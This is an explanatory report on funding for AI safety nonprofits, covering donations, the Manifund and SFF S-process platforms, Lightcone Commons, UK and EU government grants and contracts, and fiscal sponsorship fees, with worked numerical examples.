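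Small gifts can also help a charity pass the public support test, and they can help a policy group show whom it represents. Green-Lowe says that congressional offices asked CAIP pointed questions about which part of the public it represented. CAIP was the group that most wanted small donations, but it was badly placed to raise them. In a comment on his appeal, someone who works in government relations described an effective campaign to tie AI safety groups to their rich funders, and suggested that small donations might help offset it. A list of 350 donors would give lobbyists a better answer than the name of one foundation, though it would not prove that a national campaign has broad public support.

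### Visibility and deadlines

MIRI and Lightcone could reach large audiences. MIRI's book had brought it months of media coverage. Lightcone's forum, LessWrong, had about 4.2 million users in 2025, although Lightcone warns that automated visits inflate its traffic figures. Lightcone could publish its appeal of almost 15,000 words there, for people who already used its work. *Open Thread 413*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also asked readers to consider giving. An organization without a forum or a well-known writer behind it would first have to build an audience or reach one through someone else.

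MIRI says that producing and promoting its book cost far more than any income it brought in. This made sense because the book was part of MIRI's mission, but a technical research group would have to take money and attention away from its main work to do the same. On a smaller scale, Lightcone recognizes donors with a T-shirt for $1,000, a plaque at Lighthaven for $2,000, and a meeting room or similar structure named after them for $20,000.

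Public appeals also favor work that is easy to describe. Lightcone's 2025 appeal prominently features *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, for which Lightcone built the website. Lightcone claims about 30% of the credit for the project's impact, while the scenario's team puts Lightcone's share closer to 15%. Lightcone was unusually open in mentioning this disagreement, which few donors could settle.

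Three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's changes to draft laws, according to Green-Lowe, but naming them would have broken the norms of political work in Washington. He could tell the public about 406 meetings with Congress, but not the details that would have shown whether the meetings mattered. Someone deciding whether to give $500 could not have checked this, though an experienced grantmaker might have been able to check some of it in private.

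Deadlines strongly affect when people give. Before December 25, MIRI had raised only $514,853 of its eventual $1.8M, or 12% of the $4.4M it wanted from donors. Another $1,287,584 came in the last week, including $582,427 on December 31. The match and the chance to deduct a gift from that year's US taxes both expired that day, so it's impossible to tell from these figures which deadline mattered more.

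A nonprofit may not know until the last day of a fundraiser whether it can hire anyone. Partly for this reason, MIRI had put off deciding whether to add one or two people to its communications team or many more. A group with only a month of cash would have had to warn its staff before most of the money arrived.

The threat of closure also creates urgency, but it can make donors wait for one another. One person who gave Lightcone $1,000 said they had first hoped someone else would give enough to make their gift unnecessary. Publishing the minimum the organization needs to survive helps because donors can see how close it is. This works best when the organization starts fundraising early enough to reach the minimum and donors believe that reaching it would keep the organization open.

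## What do regranting and crowdfunding platforms add?

A nonprofit without a large audience can raise money through a platform that already has donors. On a crowdfunding platform, many people each pay part of a project's cost. In regranting, a donor gives money to an intermediary or a chosen individual, who decides which projects receive it. Both involve more people in choosing projects, but not necessarily more donors, because one rich person can fund ten regrantors.

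These routes supply a small part of the field's money. Manifund estimates that SFF, Lightcone Commons, AISTOF, BlueDot Impact, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself will together give about $172M in 2026, which is 9% of what it expects from all the larger AI safety funders.

### How Manifund works

On Manifund, a project's founder posts a public proposal with a funding minimum, a higher goal and a closing date. Manifund compares this to Kickstarter. Donors can talk to the founder before they offer money, and they keep their money if the offers don't reach the minimum by the closing date.

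Manifund's *Impact certificates* applies the same rule to a variant in which investors buy shares in a project's future funding or prize winnings. The variant has stayed small. In a 2024 round run with the blog Astral Codex Ten, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, compared with $1.35M in the blog's own grants.

Manifund also pays for projects through regrantors, who are people with experience in AI safety and a budget of their own. In 2025, it raised $2.25M for that year's regrantors and gave each at least $100,000 to distribute (Manifund, 2025). They typically grant $5,000–50,000 to early projects. A regrantor can approve a grant alone, and the money can arrive in less than a week. Manifund launched the program in 2023 and took the idea from the FTX Future Fund, according to *Announcing Manifund Regrants*.

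Donors to Manifund can choose a project, choose a regrantor or let Manifund decide. If Manifund decides, it may keep up to 5% of the gift for its running costs, according to its *Ways to give*.

In its first year, Manifund funded 128 projects for about $3.3M with one and a half staff. In its own funding application, *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, it set a goal of moving $10–100M in 2024. In 2025 it made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, for a total of about $6M, still below the low end of its 2024 goal.

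Even a well-known organization may not raise much on Manifund. Lightcone Infrastructure's page there shows $82,005 raised towards a $1M goal, enough to cover about 11 days of its $2.7M budget for the year. Its 2024 appeal to its own readers raised more than 25 times as much. The threat of closure probably helped that appeal, but an organization with loyal readers has little reason to rely on Manifund's donors instead.

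### Why a minimum makes it safer to pledge early

Suppose a researcher needs $40,000 to run a workshop and can do nothing useful with less. Ten people could each give $4,000. One of them would value her share of a successful workshop at $6,000, but she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other nine will pay.

If the researcher keeps whatever comes in, an early gift has an expected value of

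0.5 × $6,000 − $4,000 = −$1,000

so she waits to see what the others do. The others may be waiting for the same reason. If the platform collects her money only when the total reaches $40,000, the expected value becomes

0.5 × ($6,000 − $4,000) = +$1,000

and she can pledge on the first day. Without the minimum, she has to believe that the workshop will probably go ahead. With it, she only has to believe that the workshop is worth her $4,000 if it does. Her pledge also makes the other nine more confident.

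Economists and Manifund both call this an assurance contract. It would protect donors to an organization in CAIP's position, but it doesn't create interest in a project, as CAIP found when one of its requests on Manifund raised nothing.

A donor may still hold back, hoping somebody else will pay, and a pledge ties up money until the closing date. The protection also depends on the founder setting an honest minimum. A founder who needs $40,000 but sets the minimum at $5,000 will collect the pledges more often, and some donors will pay for a workshop that never happens. Manifund lists Lightcone's project as an active grant with 8% of its goal raised, so donors have reason to check the minimum as well as the goal.

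### The S-process

SFF uses a different method to combine several people's judgment, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), mainly to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money. Recommenders, who evaluate the applications, each draw a curve for every applicant showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. The curves usually fall, because an applicant's first $50,000 tends to matter more than its tenth.

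The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm that lets recommenders take turns allocating money. Each recommender draws curves showing how much they value giving each applicant another dollar, given what the applicant has already received. On each turn, the recommender's next bit of money goes to the applicant for whom they value it most. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them distribute another dollar. Everyone can see simulated results, discuss them and revise their curves before the donor decides.

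Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are evaluating a research lab and a training course. They score each successive $50,000 as follows.

| Money to the applicant | Ana: lab | Ana: course | Ben: lab | Ben: course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Second $50,000 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Third $50,000 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth $50,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The donor lets each of them distribute $100,000, and they take turns giving $1,000 at a time. Both start with the lab, so they split its first $50,000 equally. Ben then switches to the course, which he scores at 7, while he scores more money to the lab at 2. Ana stays with the lab. Each has $75,000 left, so the lab ends up with $125,000 and the course with $75,000.

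If the donor trusted only Ana, the lab would get $150,000 of the $200,000 and the course $50,000. If he trusted only Ben, the amounts would be reversed. The split therefore depends as much on his trust in each recommender as on their opinions of the applicants.

Ben gains nothing by doubling all his scores, since he can only spend his own $100,000. But he could pretend to see no value in the lab and let Ana pay for it. He would then put all his money into the course, and each applicant would get $100,000, which he prefers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an SFF recommender four times, acknowledges in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

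The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how often the panels disagreed. Twelve recommenders worked in a main panel and two smaller ones focused on fairness and freedom. They recommended $34.3M, over a quarter of it as matching pledges. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 33 had funding from only one panel, not counting a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views. Many of those applicants might have received nothing if a single committee had needed to agree.

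MIRI is an extreme case, with $1.56M of its $1.61M coming from the freedom panel and only $46,000 from the main panel. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, sat on the main panel, so a conflict of interest may explain some of the gap.

The amounts are hard to predict. SFF had expected to distribute $10–20M in that round. It expected the freedom panel to recommend $2–4M, but the panel recommended $14M, while the fairness panel recommended slightly less than its expected minimum. An applicant could get much more or less than it had planned for, depending on how much Tallinn trusted the people who liked it.

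Scrutiny is uneven too. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the 2026 round complains that SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour skimming 150–200 applications, or about 20 seconds each, and doesn't think they read any application in full. Another recommender's curves initially put no value on giving any applicant more than $1.7M, which apparently wasn't what that person believed.

SFF's staff replied that recommenders divided up the applications and each had to form opinions on only 50. Even then, a recommender who spent all of the suggested 30 hours on those 50 would have 36 minutes per application. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms and said the process was breaking down under more than 200 applications, though his overall view remained positive. The critic also guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

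Another complaint was that SFF is slow. It runs one round a year, and applicants wait five months from the deadline for a decision. SFF partly makes up for this with speculation grants, which selected people can approve early. They approved over $8M of these grants in April and May 2026. In the standard process, applicants also need a speculation grant to be sure of full consideration, even if they don't need money urgently.

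### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, announced a platform that uses the S-process for many donors at once. He planned four rounds a year, with decisions two months after each deadline (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). The application has four required sections, on the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Applicants can keep editing it after submitting it, and the platform imports some recent applications to other funders.

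The platform's recommenders, called evaluators, can stick to subjects they know. This should ease the overload at SFF, but an unusual project could fall outside every evaluator's specialty. The funder pays an extra 2% to the evaluators who direct the money and 3% to the platform, so a $100,000 grant costs $105,000. Large funders pay lower rates.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose their budgets are equal, and one would give at most $100,000 and the other at most $150,000. They each pay half of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. The project receives $150,000, not $250,000, so two interested funders don't necessarily bring in more money than one.

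They do make the project safer. If the second funder leaves before the next round, the first would still be willing to pay $100,000. If the first leaves, the second would pay the full $150,000. In each case the project loses less than the departing funder's contribution, if the remaining funder has enough money and hasn't changed its mind. Two unconnected grants of the same size would not protect the project in this way unless the remaining donor offered to make up the difference.

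Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25M. His tentative list of pledges came to about $24M, including $5M from Moskovitz and $10M from Tallinn that was conditional on $10M from others. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI.

Applications for Lightcone Commons' first round closed on August 23, and recommendations were due around October 23. By November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided. That month, Manifund estimated $45M for the platform in 2026, about twice what Habryka had planned for the first round. The second round isn't due to finish until January 2027, so the first probably grew a lot.

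Funders can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. Suppose one of these grantors gives a project $10,000 now. If the project wins $50,000 in the next round, $10,000 of that goes back to the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. If it wins nothing, the project keeps the original $10,000 and the grantor's budget isn't repaid. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get some money within two weeks this way, but he expected few such grants in the first round.

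### Pooled funds and the 2:1 match

A pooled fund combines several donors' money and lets its managers choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants of about $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to independent researchers and people changing careers. BlueDot Impact makes fast grants to individuals and new projects. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) had raised about $30M over three years by mid-2026. It also joins larger efforts such as the Alignment Project, where the UK AI Security Institute lists it as a partner.

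In 2023, Open Philanthropy tried to make two pooled funds less dependent on it: the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had been providing a substantial part of their budgets and paying all the running costs of the organization behind them. Both funds' chairs also worked for Open Philanthropy and agreed to step down as chairs.

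For six months, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a match. It offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5M per fund. The match excluded the largest donors, partly to keep the funds from becoming dependent on another large donor.

At that rate, Open Philanthropy would still pay two-thirds of the matched total, so the funds would still depend heavily on it. But the match gave other donors more say over how much Open Philanthropy paid. If they stopped giving because they thought a fund was doing badly, Open Philanthropy's contribution would stop too.

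The Long-Term Future Fund had expected about $120,000 a month from other donors. It raised $1.75M from them in about four months, more than three times the expected rate, and so claimed its full match. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3M by then, though that was also ahead of its forecast. Some donors might have given without the match, and the Long-Term Future Fund still closed in 2026.

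A donation election lets many more people decide who gets funded. Effective Ventures' *EA Forum Donation Election Fund 2025* (2025) let users of the Effective Altruism Forum vote on how to divide donated money among the three most popular candidates. Donors did not get extra votes. The forum's team matched only the first $5,000. A vote among hundreds of readers also involves less investigation than a grantmaker can do. AI safety groups have to compete there with charities for other causes, and a win gives them welcome extra income but not enough reason to hire staff.

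### Who benefits most

These platforms are most useful to newcomers. Manifund's average grant would support one independent researcher for about three months at a typical stipend of $100,000 a year, but would fund a ten-person group that spends $2M a year for less than five days. SFF's average recommendation in 2025, about $390,000, would fund that group for ten weeks.

Few of these grants come with a promise of renewal. SFF chooses its recommenders for each round, and *SFF is very suboptimal* points out that nobody there is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. Funders can leave Lightcone Commons between rounds. But quarterly rounds let an applicant try again after three months, while missing SFF's annual round could mean waiting a year.

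Applicants also have to decide how much to reveal publicly. Lightcone's proposal on Manifund listed its staff costs, property costs and expected income. It also described investigations into two named organizations, but left out much of what Lightcone had learned about FTX's collapse because sources had asked for confidentiality. Donors reading a public page may therefore miss the most important evidence, and a policy group might not be able to publish its plans at all.

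Lightcone Commons' *Apply* offers more privacy, since by default only funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application. But the first evaluators included Soares of MIRI, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI and Habryka himself, so an applicant may be showing its plans to people who run organizations that compete with it for money. Soares and Mowshowitz were also SFF recommenders in 2025, so an applicant that failed to convince them there could be evaluated by them again on *Apply*.

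For some projects, the main benefit of a small grant is that it brings them to the attention of larger funders. *Why self fund your regranting* cites Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research, which started with an $8,000 grant from Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor. Manifund's founder mentioned the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest. Timaeus, a research group, used regrantors' published reasons for supporting it as evidence in applications to larger funders such as SFF. In 2025, SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, three-quarters of which depended on the group finding matching donations.

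## Can government grants and contracts replace private donations?

Governments pay AI safety nonprofits through research grants and procurement contracts. A grant supports work the applicant proposed, while a contract buys a service the government specified. Either can be much larger than a typical grant on a platform like Manifund. But the main programs are small compared with private philanthropy, and where a full list of recipients is available, universities win most of the research grants.

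### Grants and contracts

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, leads it on behalf of a coalition of funders. Applicants choose their own research question within broad priorities. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients sign a funding agreement with milestones, deliverables and a payment schedule, and the money is neither an unrestricted gift nor payment under a contract. Recipients own any resulting intellectual property, but the funders can use it anywhere for free and let others use it too.

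With a contract, the buyer decides what it needs. In the tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission seeks help enforcing the law of that name. Contractors have to run workshops on how AI models could cause harm, develop tests for those risks and brief officials regularly. They may also have to do red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The Commission will keep the new tests private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for them, but also means a nonprofit probably can't publish the tests or reuse them in its own research.

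Some government contracts add a large sum to an organization's income, but much of the money has to go to specialists hired for the work. AISI needed an organization to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025). Stotles' *International Resource* gives the contract's value as £720,000 and the supplier as Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

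Government grants and contracts contribute little to a nonprofit's general costs. Grants from the Alignment Project cover 100% of eligible project costs, which leaves no surplus. A contract helps only if its price is higher than the cost of the work. If a nonprofit keeps 20% of the price after paying for the work, it needs $5M in contracts to replace $1M of general support. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly its public research.

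### The main programs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant programs that accept nonprofits, including foreign ones. They are the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund (described in the institute's *Grants*), and the Systemic Safety Grants, which pay for research on protecting things like hospitals and financial markets from AI-related failures.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, which develops ways to prove mathematically that critical systems are safe. ARIA expected to use both contracts and grants for one of the program's calls in 2024. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, issued the tender described above. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its value at €9.08M.

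| Program | Total | Size of award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | over £27M | £50,000–£1M | Closed |
| AISI Challenge Fund | no figure | £50,000–£200,000 | Launched March 2025 |
| AISI Systemic Safety Grants | up to £4M | up to £200,000 | Closed |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59M | £2.5–3.5M in the latest call | Quarterly reviews |
| European AI Office tender | €9.08M | Six lots | Closed August 2025 |

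Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* is the source for ARIA's award size and lists October 31, 2026 as the cut-off for one batch of proposals. Nonprofits can apply, but the work is specialized. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* asks for teams that can build security software and use AI to prove that the software has the properties they claim. ARIA expects to fund only a few teams and may make no awards in some quarters.

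The British programs in the table total about $120M, excluding the Challenge Fund, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project ($7.5M, or £5.6M). The EU tender adds roughly $10M. If nonprofits received all of this in a single year, it would be about 7% of the $1.85B that Manifund expects from the larger private funders in 2026, and less than the $160M that Coefficient Giving gave to Resolution alone. Nonprofits actually receive much less each year because the money covers several years and a lot of it goes to universities.

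The Alignment Project is partly privately funded. OpenAI provided about a fifth of its funding, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project's coalition also includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. A nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies, as METR does, would have to ask which member was paying for its grant.

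### Who receives the money

The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* names the recipients of all 20 Systemic Safety Grants, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the 22 teams working on the program's mathematical theory. The table counts each project once, by its lead organization.

| | AISI Systemic Safety Grants | ARIA theory teams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | 16 | 33 |
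| Independent nonprofits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Firms | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 42 |

Universities lead 79% of these projects. The two independent nonprofits are Topos Research UK and the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), which employs the AI safety theorist Vanessa Kosoy. The "other" group contains a government laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for AI), two individual researchers and a small laboratory in Glasgow.

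Perhaps few nonprofits applied, so these counts don't prove that the funders prefer universities. Both programs also covered subjects that most AI safety nonprofits don't work on, such as category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and the use of AI in courtrooms. The Alignment Project funds research much closer to these nonprofits' usual work. One of its 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

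Nonprofits did better in the EU tender, where the Commission was buying skills they already had. FAR.AI leads three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two other nonprofits, SecureBio and SaferAI, as partners, along with three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot covering harmful manipulation. But firms compete for these contracts too, and the consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks.

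The amounts are modest once several organizations share them. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5M, or €500,000 a year over three years. Six organizations splitting one lot equally would each get about €84,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher. FAR.AI probably receives more as the leader, but it also has to coordinate the others.

### METR and Epoch AI

METR lists AISI among its supporters and has a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. It describes this contract as "a small part" of its income and says donations fund its work. Its other supporters include several foundations and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED.

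Epoch AI consulted for the EU AI Office in 2026 and for the UK's science department in 2024/25. In 2025, it also produced an analysis for ARIA of successive generations of AI chips. Epoch's list of engagements may leave out those worth less than $30,000.

Both organizations produce measurements and data that officials can use, but neither relies mainly on government income. A nonprofit that trains newcomers or argues for a particular treaty would probably find it harder to sell its work to a government.

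### Applying

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled decisions for 8–10 weeks after the September 10, 2025 deadline, about half as long as applicants to SFF wait. Proposals for the EU tender were due on August 25, 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and FAR.AI announced more than five months later that it had won its lot.

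The main sections of a first application to the Alignment Project were a problem statement and a plan of up to 500 words each, plus 200 words on the budget. AISI received more than 800 first applications and invited 101 applicants to write a full proposal. Those applicants worked with an AISI researcher to improve their plans, and 60 of them received grants.

An applicant therefore had at most a 7.5% chance of funding at the start, but about 59% after making the shortlist. The average award was about £450,000, so a first application was worth around £34,000 on average. That is a good return on a few days' work, but the low chance of winning makes it a poor basis for planning next year's salaries.

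Small organizations can have trouble with the eligibility checks. AISI rejects applicants whose finances look unstable. This protects public money, but it could exclude a nonprofit that urgently needs a new funder. The smallest Alignment Project grant is £50,000, so the program doesn't suit someone who needs £10,000 for a pilot study.

Income from customers can also make a nonprofit less eligible for government grants. UK subsidy rules limit an "enterprise" to £315,000 in certain grants over three fiscal years. Nonprofits are generally exempt, but one that sells goods or services in a market may count as an enterprise. A group that sells courses or model tests should check its status before it applies, especially since the average Alignment Project award is well over the limit.

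AISI has no nationality requirement for the Alignment Project, though applicants must pass its checks. ARIA mainly funds people and organizations in the UK. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA can fund foreign applicants if it believes this will increase the program's impact in the UK.

### Getting paid

Private donors often pay in advance, but AISI normally pays monthly, after the recipient has done the work and reported on its milestones. Suppose a nonprofit wins £450,000 for a one-year project and spends £37,500 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the month it covers, the nonprofit will have spent £75,000 before it receives anything. In exceptional cases AISI may make one payment in advance. Otherwise, the nonprofit needs reserves or a donor to cover the gap.

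This would be difficult for an organization with reserves as small as Lightcone's. The Alignment Project would also be a poor source of reserves, because it pays only the direct costs of the work it funds.

Staff have to record how they spend their time in enough detail for an auditor to check. The grant can cover part of the rent and administration if these expenses directly support the project, but it can't pay for staff training or for equipment the organization will use mainly after the project ends. If the project fails, the funders may ask for some of the money back. Applicants usually can't negotiate these terms.

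ARIA's rules can be very specific. A recipient needs its written approval to spend more than £7,000 on venue hire and catering for an event, and even with approval the normal maximum is £10,000. Such rules make sense for public money, but complying with them takes time that a small nonprofit may not have.

Short projects also make hiring harder. AISI recommends 4–6 months for projects it funds directly and 6–24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A nonprofit could easily spend part of a six-month project recruiting someone to do the work. AISI allows applicants to include recruitment time in their plans, but the nonprofit may need other funding to pay the new employee when the grant ends.

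### When a government changes its plans

ARIA had planned to give £18M, almost a third of the Safeguarded AI budget, to one nonprofit for machine learning research. It paid up to five teams to spend 3.5 months preparing proposals, and opened the competition to other teams until October 1, 2025. It also accepted teams that would have to start a new nonprofit. The winner would have needed strong governance and security, and ARIA wanted the research done in the UK.

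On November 28, 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities he had wanted the nonprofit to develop would soon appear anyway, so he would probably have chosen no winner. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

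Dalrymple had a sensible reason to save the £18M, and a private funder might have done the same. But the applicants had little protection. Any team that had turned down other work or begun setting up an organization would have needed a new plan. The case also shows that government funding can disappear without an election or a change in policy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also changed its plans for the Alignment Project. When it announced the first 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer more academic grants. A nonprofit that had counted on a second round would have to replace that income, and it may not be eligible for the academic grants.

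Money already under contract is safer. FAR.AI can plan its work for the EU over three years, although it still has to find funding for everything else. But when a funder pays in arrears and then stops, a nonprofit may not recover money it has already spent, and in the example above up to £75,000 would be at risk. If a donor who pays for a year in advance stops giving, the organization still has money and time to adjust.

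Losing government money can also threaten a US charity's tax status. A nonprofit that uses government money to become less dependent on one donor could fail the public support test if the government funding ends and only that donor remains.

### Advice and criticism

Government grants are of little use for lobbying. AISI doesn't allow recipients to spend its money on lobbying, whether by their own staff or a hired firm. The Center for AI Policy could not have used an Alignment Project grant to pay for its main work in Congress. A group that does both research and lobbying could use government money for the research, but it would need private donors for the lobbying and would have to account for the two separately.

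Government funding can also restrict what researchers publish. AISI decides case by case whether a project's results need approval before publication. Epoch AI tries to keep full editorial control over anything it publishes. It prefers to make its work public, but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Epoch doesn't recommend policies, so it has less reason than an advocacy group to come into conflict with a government client.

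The conflict is more serious for a nonprofit that judges how well a government is doing its job. If it had a contract with the European AI Office and thought the Office was enforcing the AI Act badly, it would have to criticize its own client. It could reduce the pressure by keeping the contract small and having other donors ready, but it would still have a reason to soften its criticism.

A government could punish a critic by choosing another applicant next time, without cancelling any existing funding. AISI gives no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, so a nonprofit that lost out would find it hard to tell whether its criticism had mattered. It might become more cautious even if AISI treated critics fairly.

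Government money creates fewer conflicts of interest for an organization that mainly studies AI companies. METR can assess a company's model for the European AI Office without taking the company's money. Government work also gives nonprofits a chance to influence decisions. Epoch prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government, because their questions help it choose what to study.

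Winning one contract may also help a nonprofit win another. SecureBio (2026) calls its work for the European AI Office its second major government contract for biological threat tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Having two government clients gives it some protection if either changes its plans. A government research grant also counts in full toward the public support test, which helps a US charity that depends on one private foundation, although a contract for services usually doesn't.

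Government budgets also don't rise and fall directly with the value of AI companies. If AI shares fell sharply, several of the field's largest donors might have less to give at the same time, but a government that had signed a contract would still owe the agreed price. A nonprofit could use that contract to keep a few staff employed while it looked for other money. It would benefit most if it had won the contract before the fall, because competition for government money would probably increase once private donors cut back.

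## What do fiscal sponsors and universities provide, and what do they charge?

A new research team may find a willing donor before it can legally accept the money. Many donor-advised funds and private foundations give only to public charities, and a group of researchers who have just left their jobs isn't one. They can join a host that can accept these grants, either a fiscal sponsor or a university. The host lets them approach more donors and takes over much of their paperwork. In return, it keeps part of their income, and they come to depend on it as well as on their donors.

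### Two forms of sponsorship

Fiscal sponsors, which are existing charities, usually take on projects in one of two ways. Under Model A, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. Under Model C, it stays a separate organization, and the sponsor collects donations and passes them on as grants.

| | Model A: part of the sponsor | Model C: separate organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | The sponsor | The project |
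| Who owns the assets? | The sponsor | The project, once it has received the grant |
| Who is liable? | The sponsor | The project for its own work, the sponsor for checking how it spends the money |
| How does it leave? | It moves its staff, contracts and money to a new legal home | It finds another sponsor or gets charitable status |

*How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of the sponsorship team at the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, describes Model A sponsorship, in which the sponsor accepts grants, runs the payroll, files the taxes and applies for work visas. The sponsor also has the final say over money that the project's leader raised. Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), from a sponsor outside AI safety, adds that the sponsor owns the project's intellectual property unless a written agreement says otherwise. An AI safety team should get that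 agreement before it writes any code, since it would need the code if it left the sponsor.

Under Model C, the project has more freedom but also more work, because it hires people and signs contracts itself. In an example from Northeastern Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), the project sends its sponsor an expense report every quarter. These records matter even more when money goes abroad. Staff at Manifold, whose charity runs Manifund, collected warnings that a US charity can lose its tax exemption by sending money to individuals overseas without proof that they used it for charitable purposes.

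### What a project gets

Sponsorship gives a project access to funders that require public charity status, and lets US donors deduct their gifts before the project has its own charity. Without a sponsor, the tax authorities may treat a grant as the researcher's personal or business income. Sponsored staff still pay income tax on their salaries, according to the *FAQs* of Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects. AISafety.info, one of Ashgro's customers, credits it with working out how to pay a team spread around the world.

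A Model A project doesn't have to pass the public support test, because it is part of a charity that does. This helps a team with a single private donor. However, the donor's money counts in the sponsor's own test, so a sponsor with one very large project and a few small ones could have trouble passing.

Rethink Priorities has hosted several young AI research groups, including Epoch AI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* reports that Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024 and expected them to spend $6.45M that year. Four full-time staff handled the projects' operations for much of the year. Epoch's director says the team freed hundreds of hours of work and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without it. He wrote this for his sponsor's promotional page, but it is plausible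 for a research group with few administrators.

Sponsored projects still have to find their own donors. Rethink Priorities coordinates and reviews grant applications but doesn't write them or speak to funders for its projects. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit, offers an answer within two weeks of an introductory call but asks applicants to have strong funding prospects. It also wants them to spend at least $100,000 a year.

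A smaller group may be better off registering as its own charity. In a comment on *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, one reader recommends a short IRS form for US groups that expect no more than $50,000 in funding. Approval might take a few months, but the group then pays no sponsor fees.

Sponsorship is also a poor fit for lobbying. Ashgro can't support candidates for office, and it limits how much its projects do to influence legislation. Every project also has to follow its sponsor's rules on expenses, hiring and travel. A new team may welcome ready-made rules, but they can become a nuisance once it has its own way of working.

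### How much of a $500,000 grant reaches the work?

*How to accelerate your new EA organization* puts typical sponsor fees at 6–10% of income, sometimes more, with extra charges for help such as recruitment. Ashgro usually charges 5–10%, depending on the project's size and complexity, and Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of a project's spending.

Terms vary between two other sponsors. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's undated entry *Rethink Charity* lists a fee of 7% on the first $200,000, 3.5% on the next $800,000 and 2% after that. Rethink Charity is separate from Rethink Priorities. Social Good Fund is a general sponsor, and its *Sponsorship Admin Cost* lists fees of 8% for Model A and 6.5% for Model C projects in the US, plus $29 a month. Its fee can reach 20% on government grants, which take more work to administer.

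Universities charge for indirect costs, such as buildings, libraries and administration. They usually state the rate as a percentage of direct costs, which are what the research group itself spends. If a grant of G has to cover both, and the rate is r, the group can spend

G/(1 + r)

At a 50% rate, the university therefore takes a third of the grant, not half. Rates vary by university and funder. Large US universities often charge federal agencies more than 50%, while many private foundations refuse to pay that much. The three university rates below are examples.

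| Host | Charge | Left from $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Charity | 7%, then 3.5% above $200,000 | $475,500 |
| Ashgro | 5–10% of income | $450,000–475,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | about 7% of spending | about $467,000 |
| Social Good Fund, Model A | 8% of income plus $29 a month | about $460,000 |
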